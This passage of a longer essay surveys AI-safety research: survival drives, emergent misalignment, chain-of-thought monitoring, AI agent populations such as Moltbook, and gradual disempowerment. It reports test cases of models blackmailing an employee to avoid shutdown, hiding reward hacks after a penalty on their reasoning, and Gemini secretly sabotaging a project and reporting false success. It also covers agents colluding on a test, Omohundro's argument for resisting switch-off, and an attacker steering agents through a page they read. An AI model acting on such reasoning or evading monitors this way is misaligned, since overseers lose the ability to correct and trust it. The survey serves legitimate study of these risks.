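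One reader of Steinhardt's essay called the argument partly circular because people tend to call a system complex when they find it hard to understand, so learning that complex systems are hard to control is not very informative. The reader also complained that Steinhardt's examples mostly stop after one failed attempt. A city whose new road fills with traffic can learn from that and try charging drivers next.

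The second complaint is especially strong for a neural network. A central bank cannot rerun a recession with a different interest rate, but a developer can retrain a model from a saved copy with one thing changed. This helps only if the developer notices the failure and can still undo it.

The units of a network also differ from the parts of a city or a market because they have no goals. Drivers, for example, fill a new road because they want to get somewhere. Steinhardt replied that groups of units might behave like agents even if single units do not. He compared them to the compulsions in obsessive-compulsive disorder, which a person may defend with rationalisations. The comparison shows that this can happen in a brain, but it is weak evidence that training produces it in a network. He also pointed out that users adapt to a developer's safeguards and look for ways around them. That is true,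 but the adaptive system in that case is the model together with its users.

Developers train a neural network towards a target, which gives them a means of control that meteorologists lack, since weather has no target. But training optimizes the network for the target that developers measure, which may differ from the one they have in mind.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Steinhardt's evidence of emergence included work by Jason Wei and colleagues, who in 2022 collected examples of "emergent abilities", which small language models lack and larger ones have. On some arithmetic problems, for example, scores stayed near zero until models reached a certain size, then rose sharply.

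In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring method. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
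| 98% | 90% |

A model that gets steadily better at getting each digit of a sum right can seem to improve suddenly if graders give no credit for a nearly correct answer. This explained many of the apparent leaps on the graphs well. It was less helpful to people who needed to know when a model would become useful or dangerous, since a nearly correct sum is still wrong. The dispute over these leaps is now mostly of historical interest, and researchers have moved on to studying how training a model on one subject can unexpectedly change its behaviour on others.

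### Would a network try to survive?

Companies and bureaucracies tend to protect themselves partly because those that don't are more likely to disappear. Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *The Resource Frame* (revised in 2026) that training does not select for survival in this way. Evolution kept animals that survived and reproduced, so survival shaped all their abilities, whereas training keeps weights that do well on tasks and does not score the network's own survival. Drexler compares AI models to domestic animals, which breeders select for being useful and pleasing to people. Dairy cows, for example, give far more milk than their wild ancestors did but need people to look after them.

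Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that an AI does not need to inherit a survival drive, because almost any goal gives it a reason to survive. Even a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off, since it can't win if it is off. Suppose that completing a task has value V, that someone will switch the system off first with probability p, and that preventing this would cost c. A system that cares only about the task should prevent the switch-off whenever

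pV > c.

If V is 100 and p is 10%, it should accept any cost below 10. The nature of the task hardly matters.

Drexler accepts this reasoning but stresses that it applies only if the system acts to achieve a final goal, rather than merely reasoning about one. A model that answers a question and stops does not meet this condition. AI agents that work on a task for hours come closer, at least until the task is done. In response, Drexler argues that developers can divide large projects among systems with limited roles and leave the decisions to people. He claims only that such safe arrangements exist, and developers may not choose them.

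Drexler also expects models to copy survival-seeking behaviour from human writing. Tests at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, give some idea of how much this matters. In a fictional scenario, an AI with access to a company's emails learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude models sometimes blackmailed him. Their reasoning resembled Omohundro's: the AI's goal was to serve American interests, a shutdown would prevent this, so it had to prevent the shutdown.

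*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports signs of copying. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the model were continuing a story about another AI. Training a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and the goal in the scenario stayed the same.

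This supports Drexler's account of where the behaviour came from, since a drive that followed from the goal alone should not depend so much on the AI's name. It is less reassuring about the future, because a model that has learned Omohundro's reasoning from books can still act on it, and blackmail does the same harm wherever the idea came from.

### A little bad training that spreads

Emergent misalignment is the best evidence that changes to a network can have wide and unintended effects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security flaws and no explanation. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give violent advice, praise Nazi ideology and assert that AI should enslave humans. On selected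 questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

The same code had no similar effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, so the bad code alone did not cause the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than their content. They also trained models on number sequences written by an AI instructed to be evil. These sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and the models became misaligned too, especially when a question was formatted like the training examples.

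*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model wrote number sequences, and researchers deleted every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

These results support Steinhardt's warning about unintended consequences, but not his prediction about goals. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal. A model that says in one answer that AI should rule the world, and gives dangerous advice in the next, is not obviously trying to gain power.

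Researchers disagree about why the misalignment spreads. One explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from human text, and fine-tuning on bad examples makes the villainous ones more active. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a small set of internal directions, present before fine-tuning, produces the effect. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Strengthening them in a model that had not been trained on bad examples produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of similar features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

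Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that a fine-tuned model switches to an evil character. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the distance between the model's internal response to each of 822 test prompts and its average response to the bad training examples. The smaller the distance, the worse the model behaved on that prompt after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73. Rewriting the training examples in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the misalignment by about half. The internal direction that carried misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice had almost nothing in common with the direction in one trained on insecure code.

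That last finding is hard to reconcile with a single villainous character inside the model, but it is compatible with several. Another AI model graded the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of human graders, so the exact correlation is somewhat uncertain. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicts its behaviour afterwards.

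Gall's maxim that nobody can predict a system's failures from its structure looks too strong for neural networks. Betley and colleagues did not expect the effect they found, but within about 18 months other researchers could partly predict where it would appear. But these predictions require access to the model's internals, and someone must already suspect the training examples.

### A penalty that hid the cheating

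Developers often reward a model when its work passes an automatic check, and some models learn to pass the check without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers a chance to catch them planning to cheat.

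*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts, or hacks, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

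Suppose the model hacked 100 times in some period at the start, 11 of them silently. If the signs in the solutions are a good guide, it would hack about 126 times in a similar period at the end, 46 of them silently. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who read only the reasoning and counted suspicious words would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

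This resembles the way a new road can fail to relieve congestion, but the cause is simpler. A model can reduce a penalty on its reasoning by hacking less or by mentioning its hacks less. Hacking less also gives up the reward for passing the check, so training favours mentioning the hacks less. This doesn't require any part of the network to intend deception. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

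The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released, but it confirms a concern that Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had raised a year earlier in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They wrote that the chance to monitor a model's reasoning may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. The run also fits Steinhardt's advice against training a model with weak overseers. But his critics can point out that Google learned from this failed attempt at control. It found the problem by examining the solutions as well as the reasoning, and now gives it as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

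### Good training that spreads

If the effects of bad training can spread, those of good training might too. Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of making Claude Sonnet 4 behave better in three fictional tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

Training an AI on about 10,000 scenarios much like those used to test it, in which the AI always behaved well, reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers in similar scenarios also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

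The most efficient training material looked quite different from the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model itself had nothing to gain by misbehaving. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this material worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on a broader set of automated audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution more closely.

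Training a model directly on a test can be harmful, because it removes a warning sign without removing much of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model without this training.

The benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, which supports Steinhardt's advice to start early. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave.

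This evidence comes from Anthropic researchers testing their own company's models. They say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test, and they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack its rewards. Even so, the results are a problem for the view that networks resist control. A fairly small amount of well-chosen text improved the model's behaviour in situations the text never mentioned, just as 6,000 pieces of bad code had worsened it. Networks seem very easy to change, but it is much harder to predict how far a change will spread. The effects of training on advice about other people's dilemmas spread widely, while the effects of training on thousands of examples of good conduct hardly spread.

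### Models that may know they are in a test

All these results depend on models behaving the same way in tests as elsewhere. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where that is doubtful. In the scenario, an AI agent works on a fictional research project that will remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent finds messages showing that it has already objected twice and that the project leader has restricted its right to post.

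In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a data file with zeros, so that the procedure appeared to succeed but changed nothing. It reported success and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked detailed questions. The model interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. Eleven other models together interfered secretly in only one of 220 runs, although many interfered openly.

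This is closer to the resistance Steinhardt predicted than emergent misalignment is, because the model pursued an aim against its instructions and hid what it was doing. But the scenario supplied the objection, so Gemini may have been playing the part the messages gave it. The researchers also searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour, and developed this one mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the comparison with other models is not a fair ranking.

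In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini wrote that the situation might be a test. It secretly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. This difference is too small to show that suspecting a test affected its behavior. A model can also suspect a test without writing that it does.

There is better evidence that a model's beliefs about who is checking its work can change what it does. *why do models task game* reports that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability. Developers could try to fix this by penalising models for writing that they suspect a test, but after Google's accident they should expect some models to stay suspicious without saying so.

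## Moltbook and other populations of AI agents

AI agents that share a website can trade, talk and respond to rewards of their own, unlike the units of a neural network. By late 2026 researchers had records of millions of messages between such agents, so they could check directly whether a population of agents behaves like a human community.

### How Moltbook works

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. As on Reddit, members write posts, comment on them and vote them up or down in communities, which Moltbook calls "submolts". People are only supposed to watch. In March, Meta agreed to buy the site, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

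The agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model carry out tasks from its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw's scheduler, the "heartbeat", brings them back to the site. By default, it wakes each agent every 30 minutes. Once an owner has installed Moltbook, the agent regularly downloads a checklist from the site and works through it. It checks the feed, perhaps comments or posts, and stops until a later heartbeat.

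Moltbook reported 1.5 million registered agents, but most never posted. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each. It also found that the site's database was unprotected.

### Which patterns match human communities

For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), De Marzo, Marin and Garcia collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 185,000 active agents in Moltbook's first eight months. They excluded the 0.8% of posts that spam bots had flooded, which held about half of the stored comments.

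On Moltbook, as on Reddit, most posts get little attention and a few get an enormous amount. Among posts with many comments, the share with k comments falls roughly as k^(−α), where α is 2.22 on Moltbook and 1.7–1.9 on Reddit. Huge discussions are therefore somewhat rarer on Moltbook. The rate of new comments on a post falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the post's age, so a ten-hour-old post gets about a tenth as many per hour as a one-hour-old post. Earlier research found the same pattern on Twitter.

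Moltbook differs most clearly from Reddit in voting. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, it gets only about six times as many, because upvotes grow as the number of comments to the power 0.79. De Marzo and colleagues checked whether downvotes, the timing of votes, the author's popularity or heated arguments could explain this, and none did.

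Even when agent discussions show the same pattern as human ones, the cause can be different. Suppose a discussion has n comments, its longest chain of replies has length d, and its widest level has w comments. In both human discussions and those on Moltbook, d/√n falls as w/√n rises. But on Moltbook, the longest chain is usually about three comments however large the discussion gets, and extra comments only make the discussion wider. If d stays at 3 and w grows in proportion to n, then d/√n must fall as w/√n rises. Moltbook therefore fits the human pattern even though its agents hardly ever have a long exchange. For this reason, the other regularities are also weak evidence that agents interact for the reasons people do.

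### Norms, empty exchanges or hidden humans?

Some researchers think the agents have developed a society with norms. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 148,000 agents during the site's first month. They converted every post into a list of numbers representing its meaning and used a program to group similar posts within each of the 189 largest communities. A language model then read ten typical posts from each group and judged whether they followed a clear norm. It found at least one group that did in 130 of the communities.

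This shows that posts in a community resemble each other, but that could also be because the agents run on similar models or follow the same instructions. Complaints are better evidence of a norm. In February, posts that created units of a token called mbc-20 flooded the site, with over 350,000 on one day. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts about the flood in communities with no link to cryptocurrency, and 305 of them were complaints. Agents can evidently object when others break a convention, though 305 complaints is few for a site with a million posts.

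Feng and colleagues also argue that agents respond to rewards. They calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. Agents, especially popular ones, tended to post more after that post than before it. But the same result would appear if an agent's most upvoted post tended to come early, for example because more agents were voting then. An experiment that assigned upvotes at random would settle this.

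Zerhoudi and colleagues think Moltbook has the form of a social network without the function. Commenting between pairs of agents went in both directions 3.3% of the time, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. Over 91% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started. A program trained to recognise arguments found no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and the posts they responded to.

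The two teams disagree more about interpretation than about the facts, since Feng and colleagues also found very little reciprocity (2.9%). They also found that only 5.8% of posts were clearly related to the interests in the agent's own profile, compared with the 5% expected if posts and profiles were paired at random.

The best evidence about what causes the agents' behavior comes from changes to the site's instructions, a text file that its owners can edit. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to identify six changes in 40 days. New limits on posting had an immediate effect. Agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. A redesign of the checklist in March halved the number of posts per day. Much of the agents' apparent social behavior therefore depends on the instructions.

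A third explanation is that people were behind much of it. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tested this using the gaps between an agent's posts. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person may prompt it at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours give 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give 1.3. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

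The first figure is probably too low. An agent may wake regularly but post at only a fraction q of its heartbeats, chosen at random, which gives it a score of √(1 − q). An agent that posts at one heartbeat in five would score 0.89 with no human involved. Scores above 1 are harder to explain this way, but an interruption can produce them. Twenty gaps of 4 hours and one of 48 give a score of about 1.5, so the calculation has to allow for times when the site was down.

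Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after a security breach, and owners then had to log their agents back in. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li considers this confirmation of the method. The result shows that agents with irregular timing tended to have attentive owners, but an attentive owner does not necessarily tell the agent what to write.

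Li is more convincing about the posts that made headlines, in which agents founded a religion, discussed their own consciousness and declared humanity obsolete. None of the six viral phenomena in Li's study began with a clearly autonomous agent. De Marzo and colleagues respond to the broader suspicion that humans were behind the activity by arguing that people could not have directed millions of interactions one by one. Both can be right, since a few people can start the most famous discussions while software produces most of the activity.

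### Removing the busiest agents

In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (2026), Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues drew a link from each agent to every agent whose posts it commented on. A core of 343 agents, or 0.9% of the total, kept much of the network connected. The researchers then deleted agents and measured the largest group still connected, as a share of its original size.

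| Agents deleted | At random | Those with comments from the most agents | Those that commented on the most agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

When a fifth of the agents are deleted at random, almost all the remaining agents stay connected in one group. Deleting the most active commenters instead splits the network into disconnected groups. Human networks with a few very well-connected members show the same contrast.

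It is less clear that anything important would break. One account had written over 120,000 comments, and Li found that four accounts produced about a third of all comments in the first weeks. Some of the best-connected agents were probably spam bots, and Moltbook might work better without them. Links matter much less on Moltbook than in banking, because an agent that loses a commenter carries on as before. The result would matter more in a network where agents depended on each other for information or money.

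### Conventions that spread by copying

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hidden humans. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had language models play a naming game. In each round, two agents each chose a name from a list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they did not. Each agent could see only its own recent rounds, yet the whole population settled on one name. Some names won more often than others even when single agents showed no preference between them, so testing one agent would not have revealed the group's bias.

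The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. Once this committed minority was large enough, the rest of the population switched to the new convention.

Something similar happened outside the laboratory in May and June 2026, when AI agents taking a timed test at OpenAI discovered that they could edit some small German wikis and began leaving each other questions and answers. Nobody had asked them to cooperate. Most were active for only an hour or two, and they remembered nothing from one run to the next. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed 1,201 usernames from the complete record, which includes what each agent could have seen before it wrote.

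The agents mostly copied, and did so in proportion to what was in view. If two in ten recent usernames contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers put "Scout" in theirs. When two ways of writing something competed, the probability that an agent used form A was

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ,

where ρ is the share of A in what the agent could see. The numbers μ_A and μ_B represent habit, meaning how often an agent writes A or B when it sees only the other form. Their sum averaged 0.09 for terms that the agents had invented, such as "R4" for the fourth round of a task, and 0.28 for things like capital letters, where the model already had habits.

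The difference affects how long the first writers' choice lasts. If each generation of agents sees only what the previous one wrote, the distance between ρ and its long-run level is multiplied by 1 − μ_A − μ_B each generation. After ten generations, 0.91¹⁰, or 39%, of the initial distance remains for an invented term, compared with 0.72¹⁰, or about 4%, for a typographic form.

The same formula suggests how an attacker could steer such a population. Suppose the agents have no habits, and a share c of all writers always uses A. Then the share that still uses B, 1 − ρ, is multiplied by 1 − c in each generation. If c is 5%, that share halves about every 14 generations, until nearly everyone uses A. Habits limit the attacker's influence. If μ_A and μ_B are both 0.045, A's share would be 50% without the writers who always use it and 68% with them.

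De Marzo and colleagues worry most about newly invented procedures and claims about the right answer, because agents have no old habits that would make them resist these. An attacker would only need access to a page the agents read, not to the models. The log does not record what each agent read, but the text in front of an agent predicted its wording well. When the page and other recent writing favoured different forms, agents followed the page 72% of the time.

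Copying is useful if agents copy whoever is doing well. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) compared language models with people and with simpler search programs in a game where players look for the best spot on a map. The language models copied the most. But for them, the correlation between how much a player copied and how well it did was only 0.25, compared with 0.87–0.90 for two of the search programs. The language models' guesses also soon became very similar.

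### Kinds of multi-agent risk

The 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues divides the failures of AI populations into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they have compatible goals but fail to act together. They come into conflict when their goals differ and they harm each other or waste resources. They collude when they cooperate although people want them to compete or to check each other. The report also lists seven factors that make such failures more likely:

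- Agents lack information about each other or have reasons to hide it.
- Effects spread through the network that connects them.
- Competition favours undesirable kinds of agent.
- Feedback loops make the whole system unstable.
- Agents cannot make credible promises.
- A group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has.
- Having many agents creates new openings for attackers.

The evidence for collusion is strong. Pricing programs have kept prices high in many simulations, and the agents on the German wikis helped each other through a test that each was supposed to take alone. Hammond and colleagues can cite the flash crash as an example of a feedback loop. Zerhoudi and colleagues found agents on Moltbook publishing access keys to other services, which illustrates the security problem.

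There is much less evidence of conflict. Feng and colleagues report that agents on Moltbook are less hostile to each other than people are online, and tend to withdraw from hostile exchanges. This is weak evidence of how they would behave if their owners were competing for the same money. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) extends the list using scenarios about electricity grids and welfare systems. The scenarios show how a failure could unfold, but not how likely it is.

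A traffic experiment provides good evidence of miscoordination. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of a GPT model choose between two roads every day. A road used by n of the N drivers took

20 + 80n/N

minutes, so an even split took 60. When a daily message told all the agents which road had been less crowded the day before, the average was 64 minutes. The researchers then added a warning that many drivers were expected to switch to that road. Almost all the agents avoided it, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

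With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would need only 26.4 minutes (20 + 80 × 4/50). Yet no agent switched for 100 rounds, apparently because each expected the others to switch and crowd the emptier road.

Twelve groups of people stayed close to an even split, including those that saw the same warning. Their differing reactions seem to have protected them. Variety also helped the agents. When groups of 20 agents received only the previous day's travel times, their trips averaged 71 minutes. Giving the warning to 5 of them cut the average to 65, while giving it to all 20 raised it to 95. The result also depends on the model. Claude Haiku and Gemini shifted in the same direction without getting stuck on one road, and so did the GPT model when it could reason before answering.

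In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to take the emptier road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. If the agents were acting for customers, those customers would have had longer trips because their agents behaved alike.

### Why a thousand agents may be little better than ten

Likeness also limits how much a group of agents can know. Suppose n agents estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

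(nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²)/n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Adding agents shrinks the second term but does not change the first. If ρ = 0.3, the variance is 0.37σ² with ten agents and 0.3007σ² with a thousand. The typical error, the square root of the variance, falls only from 0.61σ to 0.55σ, whereas with independent errors it would fall from 0.32σ to 0.03σ. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives a similar limit for agents that vote. Their answers are never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, however many agents there are.

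Several studies have measured ρ for language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 small models to estimate quantities that nobody could be expected to know exactly.

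| Who answered | Correlation of errors | Most independent answers they could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Three forecasters (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Different small models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Copies of one small model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 1.1 |

For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical correlation of 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters, which would make a large crowd equivalent to about three to ten independent people.

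Part of any such correlation arises because some questions are hard for everyone. Kohli tested this by grouping questions by how much people disagreed about them, and found that difficulty explained only a small part of the lost accuracy on the main question set. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%.

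Better models may not solve the problem. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a comparison of more than three hundred models in which the larger and more accurate ones had the most strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

Discussion between agents doesn't help much either. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, using a team of 30 copies instead of a single agent reduced error by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been at least 74% if the copies' errors on each question had been independent and had no shared bias. Three rounds of debate removed 93% of the disagreement within teams but left their shared error almost unchanged, so a user who took agreement as a sign of reliability would have been misled.

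Mixing models reduces errors somewhat. Teams of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies, though no mixture beat the most accurate model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. On a set of difficult science questions, wrong answers fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. On the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, the diverse groups also gave fewer right answers, because they more often failed to agree on any answer.

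Steinhardt's advice to use a variety of models therefore requires testing whether the models make different mistakes, since different brand names don't guarantee this. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

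## An economy that no longer depends on people

Companies and governments have always needed people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need is a large part of why they serve people at all, and that AI could remove it. In the paper's scenario, firms, ministries and households each find good reasons to rely on AI a little more, and together their choices leave people with almost no influence over the future. This can happen without any AI being hostile or planning a takeover.

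### Why institutions serve people

Someone in a rich country can buy a coffee whenever they like because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work to supply it, mostly to earn a living. The buyer can pay because they also do work that somebody wants. As of 2024, payments for labour in the United States had stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending made up about 70%. These figures predate the wide use of AI agents, so they show how much the economy depended on people but not whether AI has begun to change that.

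People also influence the economy deliberately, through strikes, boycotts and votes, but Kulveit and colleagues think the economy's dependence on human work and spending matters more. They think people overlook this dependence because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

They make similar arguments about states and culture. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Beliefs and customs need people to pass them on, so a belief that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. This set only a weak limit, since ideologies have killed millions of people without dying out.

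### How AI could remove the need

Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but somebody has to work out which sum to do. AI may eventually do the arithmetic and work out which sum is needed.

Wages might rise before they collapse. Suppose a product takes ten one-hour steps, and machines take over nine of them. A worker can now finish ten products in the time that one used to take, so employers may pay workers more. Once a machine can do the tenth step too, nobody will pay a worker more than the machine costs. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified economic model with the same pattern, so a few years of rising wages would not be good evidence against their scenario.

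Firms would have strong reasons to replace workers with AI. They can copy an AI system, and they owe it no minimum wage or pension. People who expect AI to take over a profession may also stop training for it, which gives employers fewer workers to hire and another reason to use AI.

The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments but have a shrinking share of economic and political power. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy.

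One institution may be able to correct another, but doing so can give it more power over citizens. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI profits to give everyone an income. Citizens would have money to live on, but they would depend on a government that no longer relied on their taxes. Similarly, a state that regulates AI-made media to protect its citizens gains more control over what they read about the state.

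Companies can also use their profits to weaken the institutions that are supposed to restrain them. The tobacco industry, for example, influenced government policy and public attitudes for decades. This example only partly supports the paper, because many governments eventually restricted smoking. The people who pushed for those restrictions had votes, jobs and money, sources of influence that this scenario would weaken.

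### Alexander's ascended economy

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to help humanity, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother who drives one of the cars wants to take her child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the executive with software and robots. An automated fund buys its shares, and its batteries go into lorries that carry materials between other automated companies. Every change is profitable, but the economy ends up growing without benefiting anyone.

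Such an economy would have to supply itself. In Alexander's smallest example, one company makes mining robots from steel, and another uses those robots to produce steel. To add invented numbers, suppose a robot takes 2 tonnes of steel to build and mines enough ore for 3 tonnes before it wears out. Then 100 robots produce enough steel for 150 new ones, and the two companies can grow without any other customers. If each robot yields only 1.5 tonnes, 100 robots produce enough steel for just 75, and the two companies shrink unless someone else pays for more.

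Alexander doubted that anyone would build such a loop on purpose, because companies are created to sell things to people, or to other companies that do, and people ultimately own them. But he thought it could happen by accident, and mentioned two pricing programs that once pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million.

He also suggested that small distortions could compound along a chain of a hundred companies. If each company passed on 99% of what the next one wanted, 37% of the final customer's wishes (0.99¹⁰⁰) would reach the far end. At 95%, less than 1% would. But distortions don't simply multiply in real supply chains, because a company can refuse goods it cannot use or sell. This protects people as long as they are the customers with most of the money.

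### Christiano's two failures

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered a reason why people might not notice what was happening. His 2019 essay *What failure looks like* argues that AI will be much better at achieving easily measured goals than other goals. For example, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and a police force that uses AI to reduce complaints may end up suppressing them. Google's accidental penalty, which led a model to mention its cheating less often but not to cheat less, was a small case of the same problem.

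At first, people would notice such failures and choose better measures. Christiano expects that choosing them would become too complicated for people to do without AI, and that this AI would also be pursuing something easy to measure. Investors in very profitable companies might try to do good with the money, while their advisers manipulated them into thinking they had succeeded.

In the second half of the essay, some of the AI systems do seek influence. They behave well while it is useful to them. Then a war or a cyberattack causes many automated systems to fail at once, and people cannot regain control. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is much closer to the first half, which ends without any clear moment of defeat.

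In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared handing work over to AI with hiring 100 billion employees. The AI systems could stop people from taking the work back, and even if they didn't resist, people would have nobody else to do it.

### Critch's production web

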